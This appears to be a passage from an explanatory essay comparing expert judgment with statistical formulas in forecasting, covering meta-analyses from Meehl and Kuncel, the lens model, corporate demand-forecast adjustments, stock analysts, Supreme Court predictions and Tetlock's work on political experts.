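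Grove and Meehl had already described this review in more detail. It covered 136 studies with 617 separate comparisons, on outcomes from medical diagnoses to parole violations and company bankruptcies. To be included, a study had to test both methods on the same cases, and the formula could not use information that the human lacked. In most studies the humans had extra information. Grove and Meehl called a study decisive if the gap in accuracy was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct predictions. By this standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 showed roughly equal accuracy, and eight favoured the human.

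Grove and Meehl count ties in the formula's favour because a formula usually costs less. That is a sensible way to choose a method, but it isn't evidence of accuracy. On accuracy alone, people tied with the formula in 64 of 136 studies and beat it in eight, often with the help of extra information. The formula won the other 64. If the two methods were equally accurate, the 72 studies with a winner should have split about evenly, and a split of 64 to eight is far too lopsided to be chance.

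Grove and Meehl hoped the eight exceptions would reveal an area where clinicians do better, but they found no field, profession or other obvious feature that the eight shared. They suggest that the exceptions arose from sampling error combined with the clinicians' extra information. After adjusting for how predictable each study's outcomes were, they also found that experienced clinicians did little or no better against the formula than inexperienced ones, and that years of professional education made no real difference.

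Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues asked the same question about hiring and university admissions in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013). They combined 25 samples from 17 studies and measured accuracy as the correlation between the prediction and the person's later performance.

| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
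| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic achievement | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts knew the jobs and organisations, and many had information that the formula did not use. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that an employer who hires 30% of applicants and combines the information by judgment instead of by formula loses about a quarter of the benefit of its selection procedure, measured in acceptable hires.

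These averages come from a modest number of studies, and some of the formulas had an advantage because researchers fitted and tested them on the same people. Kuncel and colleagues corrected for this in two ways. Under the stricter correction, the formula's lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though it never reversed. Judgment clearly beat the formula in at least one case, a 1964 study of 38 students in which faculty ratings correlated 0.74 with later achievement and the formula 0.54.

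### Why a fixed rule helps

The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model gives a way to work out where the experts lose accuracy. A forecaster can't see the outcome yet, and has to look at it through a set of cues, as if through a lens. If a researcher has a record of the cues, the forecasts and the outcomes, two weighted sums can describe the whole process. One sum predicts the outcomes from the cues as well as possible. The other predicts the judge's forecasts from the same cues, and so describes the judge's usual way of weighing them. The lens model equation, which Tucker published in 1964, uses these sums to break down the judge's accuracy:

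$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

- $r_a$, called achievement, is the correlation between the judge's forecasts and the outcomes.
- $R_e$ is how predictable the outcome is from the cues, measured as the correlation between the outcomes and the best weighted sum. It is a way to measure environment validity, though only for these cues and for a formula that adds them up.
- $R_s$ is the judge's consistency, the correlation between the forecasts and the weighted sum that best imitates them.
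- $G$ is how well the judge's weights match the best ones, measured as the correlation between the two weighted sums.
- $C$ is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is above zero when the judge departs from the usual weights in the right cases, or knows something useful that is not among the cues.

Suppose an admissions tutor predicts students' final marks from an entrance test, school grades and a reference. The marks are quite predictable ($R_e = 0.8$), and the tutor weighs the cues almost correctly ($G = 0.9$) but not very consistently ($R_s = 0.7$), for example by giving the reference more weight when tired. If these departures from the tutor's usual weights have no predictive value ($C = 0$), the tutor's accuracy is $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7$, or about 0.50.

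| Forecaster (invented) | Calculation | Correlation with final marks |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor, no extra insight | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.50 |
| Tutor with some insight ($C = 0.3$) | 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Formula fitted to the tutor's habits | 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Best weighted sum | 0.8 | 0.80 |

The formula fitted to the tutor's habits uses the tutor's own slightly wrong weights but applies them the same way every time, so $R_s$ becomes 1. This raises accuracy from 0.50 to 0.72, and correcting the weights adds only another 0.08. In this example, inconsistency lowers the tutor's accuracy nearly three times as much as the wrong weights do.

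Inconsistency is sometimes justified. Kuncel and colleagues give the example of an assessor who pays unusual attention to one applicant's life history after an interview. If that was right for that applicant, the assessor's $R_s$ falls but $C$ rises. According to the equation, the tutor would need a $C$ of about 0.50 to equal the formula fitted to the tutor's own habits, and about 0.69 to equal the best weighted sum.

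### Replacing a judge with a model of the judge

Researchers call the formula in the third row of the table a bootstrapping model, which is unrelated to the statistical technique of the same name that resamples data. To build one, a researcher collects a few hundred of an expert's past forecasts with the cues that were available for each, finds the weighted sum of the cues that best reproduces the forecasts, and uses that sum in place of the expert for new cases. Lewis Goldberg reported in 1970 that such a model predicted better than the clinicians whose judgments he had used to build it.

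The researcher doesn't need to know how any of the past cases turned out. This makes the method useful where outcomes take years to learn, but it also means the model includes any cue the expert wrongly relies on.

In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) collected lens model statistics for 259 tasks from 78 papers, based on nearly 320,000 judgments. (The 2008 journal version covers 249 tasks from 86 papers.) Achievement, the correlation between judgments and outcomes, averaged 0.55. A linear formula using the same cues had an average correlation of 0.79 with the outcomes ($R_e$) and 0.80 with the judgments ($R_s$). The predictions of these two formulas had an average correlation of 0.81 ($G$), and the parts of the judgments and outcomes that the formulas missed had an average correlation of 0.05 ($C$). Formulas fitted to the judges would have had an average achievement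 of 0.64, and they outperformed the judges in every type of task Karelaia and Hogarth examined.

These figures probably make the formulas look better than they are. Karelaia and Hogarth point out that a bootstrapping model can only be properly tested on new cases, but their figures come from the cases that researchers used to fit the models. Also, more than 200 of the tasks were laboratory experiments. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013) argue that earlier meta-analyses of how well bootstrapping works did not properly correct for several flaws in the underlying studies. For example, errors in recording the outcome would make both judges and formulas seem less accurate than they are.

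Experts were no more accurate than novices in this collection, but their tasks were harder to predict and their $C$ was much higher, at 0.17 against 0.03. Putting each group's averages into the equation gives estimates of accuracy, which are only rough because the product of several averages is not the average of the products. For novices, the estimates are 0.54 for the judge and 0.67 for a formula fitted to the judge. For experts, they are 0.48 and 0.50. Replacing an expert with a formula fitted to that expert would therefore improve accuracy very little, because losing the expert's insight cancels most of the gain from removing the expert's inconsistency. In their own analysis, Karelaia and Hogarth also found that bootstrapping had a smaller advantage over people with more expertise.

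A formula fitted to the outcomes would still have clearly outperformed the experts. The average $R_e$ was 0.74, which is an upper estimate of what such a formula could reach on new cases. So the experts seem to have known useful things that the formula left out, but not enough to make up for how they used the cues it included.

Experience doesn't reliably teach people the right weights. Karelaia and Hogarth looked at experiments in which participants practised a task over many trials. Participants improved, but Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that seeing the outcomes or being shown their own weights helped. Information about how the cues relate to the outcome did help. A plausible reason is that one outcome teaches very little when there are several uncertain cues. If a student with a strong test score and a weak reference does badly, the tutor can't tell whether the test was misleading,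 the reference was right, or the student fell ill. This limits what people can learn from prompt feedback, even where Kahneman and Klein's two conditions seem to hold.

### The exact weights matter surprisingly little

If consistency accounts for most of the formula's advantage, a formula with crude weights should also do well. Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that it does. As long as each weight has the right sign (positive if a higher value of the cue goes with a better outcome, negative if it goes with a worse one), changing the sizes of the weights makes little difference.

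Suppose three unrelated cues have correlations of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 with an outcome. The best formula weights them in those proportions and reaches a correlation of $\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.2^2}$, or 0.75. A formula that puts the cues on the same scale and adds them up reaches $(0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2)/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.69. It loses only 0.06, even though it gives the weakest cue the same weight as one three times as strong. Getting a sign wrong is much worse. Subtracting the weakest cue instead of adding it lowers the correlation to 0.46, and subtracting the strongest lowers it to zero. An expert who knew the ideal weights exactly, but applied them with a consistency of 0.7 and had no other insight, would reach 0.52.

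Equal weights do even better when the cues overlap, as test scores and school grades do, because shifting weight from one to the other hardly changes the total. They also avoid fitting the formula to chance patterns in a small sample. Grove and Meehl add that if the best weights differ between two clinics, an equally weighted sum will usually do better in either clinic than the other clinic's weights.

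But in the review of 136 studies, properly weighted sums gave the best results, and plain sums of raw scores did worse. Once Grove and Meehl set aside one very large study, letting one variable change the effect of another raised the hit rate by only about two percentage points.

Dawes and Corrigan (1974) found that formulas with random positive weights on average matched or beat the human judges in five different prediction problems. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, repeated the exercise with 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates and training in this kind of assessment had interviewed the candidates, tested them and watched them in group discussions. They rated each candidate on seven dimensions, such as leadership and communication, and then overall. Supervisors later rated how well the candidates did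 the job.

Yu and Kuncel kept the seven ratings but replaced the overall rating with a randomly weighted combination of them, using two methods. The first drew seven random positive weights and applied them to every candidate, repeating this 10,000 times to see how accurate such formulas usually are. The second drew new random weights for each candidate. The first method reliably beat the psychologists. In two of the three datasets, the psychologists' accuracy fell within the range produced by the second method.

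This striking result is about how people combine information. The psychologists still contributed, since every random formula used their ratings of the candidates. Earlier reviews cited by Kuncel and colleagues likewise suggest that people are good at collecting information but worse at combining it. An employer could therefore keep the interviewers and let a formula combine their scores. The evidence is narrow, since all the data came from one consulting firm's assessments between 1980 and 1999.

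### Doctors against prediction models

In medicine, formulas have a much less convincing lead. In *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) reviewed 41 studies that compared clinicians' prognoses with those of a statistical model. The median AUC (where 0.5 is guessing) was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the clinicians, so the two ranked patients about equally well.

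Of 124 comparisons of discrimination, 58 (46.7%) showed no significant difference, 31 favoured the models and 35 favoured the clinicians. Those with a clear winner were split almost evenly, whereas in the review of 136 studies, 64 favoured the formulas and eight favoured the clinicians.

Three problems limit this evidence. The 124 comparisons came from only 29 studies, so some count several times. A study with few patients can easily find no significant difference between two methods that do differ. Colunga-Lozano and colleagues rated 39 of the 41 studies as at high risk of bias.

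The models were better calibrated than the doctors in all four studies that compared calibration. If 30% of a group of patients die, a model that predicted a 30% risk of death is more useful to a family deciding about treatment than a doctor who predicted 60%, even if both rank the patients in the same order. Four studies is a small number, but the result is consistent with experts' overconfidence in other fields.

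Results in diagnosis are similar. In *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015) reviewed 31 studies of 13 conditions, including blood clots in the lungs, ankle fractures and strep throat. They included only rules that researchers had tested on patients other than those used to develop them. For each method, they recorded how many patients it classified as not having the disease, and how many of those patients actually had it.

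Sanders and colleagues found 41 direct comparisons between a rule and a clinician. In 33 of them, the two missed a similar share of cases. The rule missed fewer in two comparisons, but only by raising more false alarms, and it missed more in six. Based on their counts, the rule did better without a trade-off in seven comparisons, by clearing more patients while missing a similar share of cases. Clinicians did better without a trade-off in 14, and the other 20 were ties or trade-offs.

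Sanders and colleagues think that most of the differences come from the threshold each method uses. Suppose a doctor and a rule give every patient the same probability of a fracture, but the doctor orders an X-ray at 5% and the rule at 10%. The doctor will miss fewer fractures and order more unnecessary X-rays. Their forecasts are equally accurate, and which threshold is better depends on how bad it is to miss a fracture.

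The flaws in these studies could favour either the rule or the doctors. Researchers often applied the rule afterwards, using patients' records, when they may have known the diagnosis, and this would favour the rule. In some studies of ankle injuries and throat infections, the doctors probably knew that every patient would get an X-ray or a swab, so they could say "no fracture" without risk to the patient. This may have made them look better at ruling out fractures or infections than they are in ordinary practice.

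Doctors do better against formulas than psychologists and admissions tutors do, possibly because they have more information that the formula lacks. A doctor at the bedside can see how ill a patient looks, while a typical rule uses only a few recorded facts. In lens model terms, the doctor's $C$ is higher. This fits Karelaia and Hogarth's figures for experts, though few of their tasks were of this kind.

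A prognosis, unlike a diagnosis, can also affect the outcome it predicts. If doctors withdraw intensive treatment because they expect a patient to die, their forecast helps cause the death and then looks accurate. Some of the clinicians' success in the 41 studies could come from this, as the typhoid doctor's success did.

Many of the formulas may also be poor. Van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues (2026) call applied clinical prediction modelling poor in *The Enemies of Reliable and Useful Clinical Prediction Models*. They say that researchers develop many models with inadequate methods and never evaluate them, so the models have little effect on patient care. They list 12 problems, ranging from the data and analysis to the culture of the field, and recommend building fewer and better models. Their criticism doesn't show that doctors predict better than a good model would. But a hospital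 has to choose between its doctors and the models that exist, and the general result in favour of formulas is a weak reason to trust a model that nobody has tested.

### Were the tests fair to the experts?

Many professionals have rejected this whole line of research. Grove and Meehl refer readers to the psychologist Robert Holt for the case against always using a formula when one is feasible, and they answer objections that they say clinicians commonly raise.

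One complaint is that the studies give professionals an unnatural task. A psychologist who normally talks to patients for weeks gets a folder of test scores and has to predict an outcome that nobody asks about in practice. Karelaia and Hogarth's collection provides some evidence for this complaint. Among tasks with more than three cues, judges' average accuracy was 0.46 when the experimenter supplied the cues and 0.62 when the judges had to find or estimate them. The tasks differed in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that finding the cues made the judges more accurate. But experiments that supply a ready-made list of numbers may well underestimate what experts can do.

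But the complaint can't explain all of the results. Sarbin's counsellors met every student, and the psychologists in Yu and Kuncel's data were doing their ordinary work with people they had observed at length. Both groups still did no better than a simple formula, and usually did worse. Karelaia and Hogarth also found no overall difference in the judges' accuracy between laboratory and field studies.

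A better version of the complaint concerns cases the expert would rather not judge. Grove and Meehl excluded comparisons in which clinicians could decline to predict but the formula had to predict for everyone, with good reason, since clinicians who skip the hardest cases will seem more accurate than they are. But being willing to say "I can't tell" is a sign of expertise in fields such as weather forecasting, and a test that forbids it can't measure that skill. A fairer test would let experts decline, then compare both methods on the cases the experts accepted and on the full set. This matters less for a parole board, which has to decide every case.

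Some clinicians object that statistics describe groups, while they are treating an individual. Grove and Meehl reply with the example of a patient whose physician recommends an operation. The patient asks how often it works and how many people die from it, and would not be satisfied to hear that everyone is unique and percentages don't matter. They do admit that it is a real difficulty that a person belongs to many groups at once. The frequency of suicide, for example, will differ between people of the same age and people with the same diagnosis. This makes it harder to choose a formula, but a clinician who relies on memories of similar patients also has to decide which patients count as similar.

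People who say they use both methods, and so see nothing to argue about, still have to choose when the two disagree. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school, and the admissions committee, looking at the same facts, predicts that the applicant will do badly, the school has to accept or reject the applicant.

The most practical objection is that a formula developed elsewhere may not suit local patients. Grove and Meehl think the loss of accuracy will usually be too small to matter. If a formula is 20% more accurate than clinicians in several studies, it could lose half that advantage in a new clinic and still be ahead, unless the local clinicians are exceptional. This is a good argument where the formula starts with a large lead, as Wittman's did. It is much weaker in medical prognosis, where the median model leads by only 0.02 in AUC and a small loss would put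 it behind.

Grove and Meehl suggest that anyone who doubts a formula test it locally. A trainee or a clerk can tally its hits and misses during normal work, and after a few hundred cases the clinic will know how well it does. If the clinicians also write down their own predictions before they see the result, the clinic can also see whether they do any better than the formula.

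## When do experts add something a formula lacks?

A clinic that keeps such a tally may find that its clinicians beat the formula on some patients because they know something about them that the formula leaves out. In the clearest case, which Meehl described, a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but the forecaster then learns that the professor has just broken a leg. It would be silly to stick with 90%. A broken-leg cue is a rare, decisive fact about one case that a formula omits, usually because such facts appear too seldom in past records to be given a weight.

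Experts may also notice that conditions have changed since the past cases used to fit the formula. If they understand what causes an outcome, they may also be able to forecast it when there are too few past cases to fit a formula. Zellner, Abbas and colleagues (2021) reviewed more than 280 publications in *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* and concluded that neither approach is always better. Which one does better depends partly on the amount and quality of the data. When experts and formulas have the same information, formulas usually do better because they weigh it consistently, so experts are most likely to add something when they have information that the formula lacks.

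### Imagined broken legs

A broken leg clearly makes an evening out less likely, but clinicians more often face facts whose effect is unclear, such as a patient's new job or an unusually cheerful interview. Meehl and his colleagues warned that people who are free to overrule a formula will see too many exceptions to it.

Overruling a yes-or-no forecast improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases where the expert steps in. Suppose a formula is right in 80 of 100 cases, and three of its 20 errors are real "broken legs", where an unusual fact outside the formula changes the outcome. An expert overrules it in those three cases and in seven others where the exception is imagined. This corrects the three errors and, by luck, about one more, but spoils about six correct forecasts, so accuracy falls from 80% to about 78%.

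Laboratory studies suggest that people imagine exceptions. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) reviews experiments in which participants adjusted statistical forecasts even when they had no extra information, apparently because they saw patterns in random variation. In a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor, participants kept adjusting while a display showed them that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. In other experiments, adjustments tended to help when they responded to an event missing from the statistical forecast, such as a sales promotion, as long as the information about the event was reliable and random variation did not hide its effect.

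### What product planners know

At many companies, software forecasts demand by extrapolating each product's past sales, and then a committee from sales, marketing and production changes the forecast if it knows of something the sales history doesn't reflect. Comparing both forecasts with actual sales tests whether the changes help. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. In three of them, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to bring larger improvements, while smaller ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, and more often went in the wrong direction.

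The 2006 working paper breaks the results down further. Three of the companies were manufacturers (of medicines, food and household products) that forecast monthly, and the fourth was a retailer that forecast weekly. The table shows the error as a percentage of actual sales, before and after the planners changed the forecast.

| Adjustments | Number | Median error: software | Median error: after adjustment | Mean error: software | Mean error: after adjustment |
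|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 20.2% | 17.6% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 20.7% | 15.7% | 46.9% | 26.6% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 21.2% | 43.2% | 32.1% | 64.9% |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 25.0% | 20.9% | 40.9% | 28.5% |

Downward adjustments helped on every measure. The manufacturers' upward adjustments lowered the median error but raised the mean, which suggests that many helped a little and some made the forecasts much worse.

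The retailer's upward adjustments made its forecasts much worse. About half of them raised forecasts that were already too high, so the planners could have done about as well by picking at random which forecasts to raise. The software's original forecasts for these products were not systematically too high or too low, but after the adjustments the typical forecast was about 39% too high.

Fildes and colleagues attribute this pattern to optimism. People who have planned a promotion expect it to work. Pressure from colleagues may also play a part. Fildes and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 92% of forecasters at a large multinational thought that organisational politics influenced their forecasts. Planners who cut a forecast may also know that a customer has left or that stock has run out, while those who raise one may only be hoping for better sales.

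The size of an adjustment roughly indicates how sure the planners were. When the manufacturers' planners made a relatively large upward change, sales exceeded the software's forecast 74% of the time, compared with 55% for small upward changes. At the retailer, the figures were 61% and 36%, so the small changes were worse than guessing. Small changes may often reflect a vague feeling that the number looks wrong.

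Planners at the food manufacturer adjusted 92% of their forecasts. It's hard to believe that 92% of monthly product forecasts involved something exceptional, so this looks like what Meehl warned about. But planners may also have been trying to fix poor software. At the retailer, repeating the previous week's sales would have been more accurate than either the software or the planners' final forecasts. Some of the planners' successes may therefore show that they could improve on a bad formula, not that they knew something a good one would have missed.

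Planners can adjust a forecast in the right direction and still make it worse. Suppose the software predicts sales of 100 and actual sales are 130. Any final forecast between 100 and 160 is an improvement. A planner who correctly expects a promotion to raise sales, but enters 200, increases the error from 30 to 70. An adjustment in the right direction helps only if it is less than twice as large as it should have been, so planners need to know roughly how large an effect is as well as its direction.

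Judgment has also helped economic forecasters. *Man vs. Model* (1990), an article published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compared the forecasts of macroeconomic models before and after people adjusted them. The adjustments improved accuracy more often than not, though with significant exceptions.

### Averaging a manager and a model

A company can ask a manager for a separate forecast and average it with the formula's, instead of letting the manager change the formula's forecast. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, Blattberg and Hoch (1990) compared managers, simple models built from databases, and combinations of the two in five business forecasting situations. The combination always did better than either alone. On average, it raised R² (the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for) by 0.09, or 16%, over the better of the two, which implies an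 increase from roughly 0.56 to 0.65. They also assessed a rule that gives the manager and the model equal weight.

A manager can be less accurate than the model and still improve the average. Let $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_m$ be the typical sizes of the formula's and the manager's errors, and $\rho$ the correlation between those errors. If neither forecast is systematically too high or too low, the mean squared error of the average is

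$$\frac{\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_m^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_f\,\sigma_m}{4}$$

Suppose the formula's typical error (root mean squared error) is 10 units and the manager's is 13. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, the average of their forecasts has a typical error of about 9.3, which is below the formula's 10. If the correlation is 0.9, the average's typical error is about 11.2, and the company should use the formula on its own. A manager who talks to customers will make different mistakes from the formula and can be useful even if the manager's own forecasts are worse, while one who studies the same sales figures will tend to repeat the formula's mistakes and add little.

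Averaging also limits the damage from an imagined exception, because it halves every departure from the formula. In the promotion example, the average of 100 and 200 is 150, which is closer to the true figure of 130 than the software's forecast was. But averaging only halves a bias, so the retailer's planners would still have pushed their forecasts too high.

### How the advantage shrinks with distance

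Stock analysts who forecast company earnings can draw on plenty of information that a formula lacks, such as industry news and conversations with a company's managers. Researchers usually compare them with a random walk, a formula that predicts earnings per share will be the same as last time. By the late 1980s, most researchers accepted that the analysts were better. Brown, Hagerman and colleagues (1987), in *Security Analyst Superiority Relative to Univariate Time-Series Models in Forecasting Quarterly Earnings*, attributed the analysts' lead over time-series formulas to their better use of the information available when the formula's forecast could first be made, and to the newer information they had by the time they published their own forecasts.

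The early studies mostly covered a few hundred large firms at most, and forecasts of up to 18 months. Bradshaw, Drake and colleagues (2012), in *A Re-Examination of Analysts’ Superiority Over Time-Series Forecasts of Annual Earnings*, found that the random walk was more accurate over longer horizons and for smaller or younger firms. Their 2010 draft has the details, from more than 10,000 firms between 1983 and 2008. It measures each error as a percentage of the share price, so the gaps are easy to express in money for a $50 share:

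| Months before the earnings announcement | More accurate | Average gap on a $50 share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analysts | $1.41 |
| 11 | Analysts | $0.18 |
| 23 | Random walk | $0.07 |
| 35 | Random walk | $0.21 |

The decline is not quite smooth, because the random walk sometimes must use older earnings. At 24 months, for example, it uses earnings a year older than at 23 months, and the analysts are ahead again by about $0.33.

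Much of the analysts' lead comes from information that a formula could easily use. By the month of the announcement, a company has published results for three of the year's four quarters, but the annual random walk does not use them. When Bradshaw and colleagues used the sum of the latest four quarters instead, the analysts' largest lead at any horizon fell from $1.41 to $0.31. Analysts also have an advantage that weather and economic forecasters lack, because a company's managers can steer analysts' forecasts with guidance and have some discretion over the earnings they report. An accurate forecast may therefore partly reflect what managers chose to tell the analysts.

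Analysts are worst at forecasting young firms over long horizons, where they have the least evidence to check their expectations of growth. At 35 months, the random walk was more accurate than analysts by 1.16% of the share price for firms in their first year in the database, but by only 0.12% for firms that had been there for at least five years. The median analyst forecast was too high at 11, 23 and 35 months, and by more at longer horizons. Because the random walk assumes no growth, its forecasts were too low by a similar amount.

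Bradshaw and colleagues also tested a mixed method that extended the analysts' one-year forecasts into later years by simple extrapolation. The method predicted earnings two and three years ahead better than either the random walk or the analysts' own longer-term forecasts. Analysts apparently know something useful about the coming year, but are worse than a simple rule at projecting it into later years.

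The draft and the published article conflict on whether analysts, like the product planners, do best when they forecast a fall, so the comparison is not safe to draw. In the draft, analysts were much more accurate than the random walk when they predicted falling earnings, but the published abstract lists such forecasts among the cases where the random walk was more accurate.

### Legal experts and the Supreme Court

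Experts can also have far more information than a formula and still predict less accurately. *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004) collected predictions, made before oral argument, for every case argued before the U.S. Supreme Court in its 2002 Term. A statistical model that used only general characteristics of each case did better overall than legal specialists, who made independent predictions and could draw on everything they knew about the law and the Justices.

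Ruger and colleagues report that the experts did best at predicting the votes of the more ideologically extreme Justices and had difficulty with those in the centre. The extreme Justices are probably easier for anyone to predict. But centrists often decide close cases on a nine-member court, so the experts were weakest on the votes that mattered most to the result.

The model did particularly well in cases about economic activity, while the experts did comparatively better in cases about judicial power, meaning the authority of the courts. Technical legal rules may matter more in judicial power cases, and a specialist would know them, while a model with a few general variables would not account for them. But the Court hears fewer than a hundred argued cases in a Term, so there are few on each subject, and the difference could be chance.

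The specialists may have had a version of the broken-leg problem. Every Supreme Court case has unusual facts and a detailed legal argument, so an expert can always find a reason why this one is different. But unlike a broken leg, most of these details have no known effect on the outcome, which here is how a particular Justice votes. Knowing a case in detail helps an expert forecast only if they also know which details change the outcome.

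### When past cases are few or out of date

A formula is less useful when there is little historical data to learn from. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, reports that managers improved forecasts by selectively overriding a predictive model when historical data were limited or the environment was very uncertain. They could also make forecasts worse when they were under pressure from stakeholders or had the wrong incentives.

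*Beyond Traditional Surveillance* (Hoyt, Bergren and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting workshop in November 2024 at which 114 specialists answered questions about the coming influenza season in Pennsylvania, with five minutes for each question. One question asked for the peak number of hospitalisations, with a choice of eight ranges from "0–200" to "1,401 or more". The researchers compared the answers with a simple model, a smooth curve fitted to the peaks of only a few past seasons.

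| Range | Specialists | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 200 or fewer | 3% | 21% |
| 1,401 or more (the true range) | 5% | 7% |

The specialists had good reason to think a very low peak was implausible. The 2021/22 season had peaked at 200, but several specialists pointed out that COVID-19 had disrupted influenza in recent years. A person who knows why a season was unusual can give it less weight, while the model treated it as ordinary evidence about the next season. The specialists had two of the possible advantages of experts here, since they knew both that conditions had changed and what had caused the earlier low peak.

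However, this knowledge did not help the specialists predict what happened. Hospitalisations peaked at 4,318, more than three times the highest figure in the previous three seasons. The specialists took probability away from one wrong outcome but mostly moved it to others that were also wrong, and the model did slightly better under the logarithmic score. Some specialists relied on recent history, much like the model, and reasoned that peaks of around 1,000 would probably recur. Others gave causal reasons for a severe season, such as a poor match between the vaccine and the circulating strains. Such reasons can show that a season will be worse than usual without showing how much worse.

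Hoyt and colleagues also report that the specialists better predicted the share of cases caused by the H3 type of influenza, but this comparison is doubtful. Forecasters gave the probability that H3 would dominate the season, and the researchers then scored an answer of 40% as a forecast that 40% to 50% of cases would be H3. Someone who gives H3 a 40% chance of dominating might instead expect it to cause either almost all cases or almost none.

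The study did not compare experts with laypeople, as Hoyt and colleagues acknowledge. Members of the public who remembered the pandemic might also have doubted that the peak would be under 200. The results come from one season in one state, and a more sophisticated model might also have ruled out a very low peak. The study shows that people can sometimes spot an implausible forecast from a crude model, but not how much public health training helped them do so.

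### Checking whether an adjustment helped

Weather offices are well placed to check whether their forecasters improve on a model, because they have computer guidance and prompt feedback. Good calibration, such as Murphy and Winkler reported, is not enough to show an improvement, because the guidance may have been just as good. An office has to save both the guidance and the forecast it issues, and score them on the same days.

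A forecasting office also has to repeat the check when its guidance changes, such as when it adopts a machine-learned weather model. Forecasters may have learned, for example, to subtract two degrees for coastal towns because the old model's forecasts were that much too warm. If the new model doesn't have this error, the same correction will make their forecasts worse.

Before changing a formula's forecast, an expert should be able to name a specific fact that the formula leaves out and say what effect similar facts have had in the past. "We are running the same promotion as last spring, which raised sales by about 30%" would justify a change, but "Demand feels stronger than that" would not. The Supreme Court experts had plenty of specific facts but often may not have known their effects. The retailer's planners may have had neither specific facts nor knowledge of their effects.

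The expert should also record the formula's forecast, the adjusted forecast and the reason for the change before the outcome is known. The record should later include both the average change in accuracy and the number of adjustments that helped, because a few large mistakes can outweigh many small gains, as they apparently did for the manufacturers. As with the card player's bets, a small edge can be distinguished from chance only after many adjustments.

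The record is more useful when it is sorted by the reason for each adjustment. If a company finds that its planners are right about stock shortages but wrong about promotions, it can stop them from adjusting forecasts for promotions. Once it has recorded enough promotions to estimate their effect, it can add a promotion variable to the formula and leave the planners to look for facts that are still too rare to measure.

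## Do specialists forecast public events better than laypeople and generalists?

A company can learn which of its planners' adjustments to trust because it keeps both the forecasts and the sales figures. Specialists in politics, war and public health rarely leave such a record, because they seldom attach numbers to their predictions and few people go back to check them. Philip Tetlock checked the predictions of experts on world politics over about twenty years and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*.

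### Experts outside their own field

According to Quillette's *Inside the Superforecasters Q and A with Michael Story* (2015), 284 experts made 82,000 predictions for Tetlock between 1983 and 2003. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) gives about 29,000, probably because it counts questions answered rather than individual probabilities. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes for each question, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. At three probabilities per question, 82,000 predictions come to about 27,000 questions answered. Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and discrimination.

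Most of the forecasts looked one, three or five years ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues summarise the book's findings in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Experts forecasting in their own field struggled to do better than experts from other fields. They also struggled to beat a rule that extrapolated base rates for changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Accuracy fell the further ahead people forecast, at a rate that depended on the region, the period and the outcome.

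The main experiment in Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* compares people with doctorates in an area with people whose doctorates are in a different one. The book calls the second group "dilettantes" and defines the word only in its last appendix. Undergraduates did far worse than either group. Kahneman and Klein misleadingly described the comparison group as untrained newspaper readers. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022) is a review by the research consultancy Arb. One of the reviewers, who uses the name "technicalities", later admitted in a comment to having remembered the book as a contest between experts and top generalists.

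The book shows that knowing one part of world politics in depth adds little forecasting accuracy for people who already have advanced training in another part, but it does not show that specialists forecast no better than laypeople.

### "No better than chance"

In 2023, Tetlock and his colleagues wrote that reviewers had often exaggerated how badly the experts did, and that the book did not show their forecasts to be as poor as a dart-throwing chimp's. The harsher popular version appears in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the introduction to a 2011 debate in which Tetlock was one of the lead authors. It describes many experts as having difficulty beating a random guess, or "the proverbial dart-throwing chimp".

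Some of the confusion may come from using two scores, calibration and discrimination. If the three outcomes are about equally common, a chimp that assigns each a probability of one third will be better calibrated than overconfident experts, even if the experts discriminate much better. A reader who looks only at calibration will conclude that the chimp forecast better.

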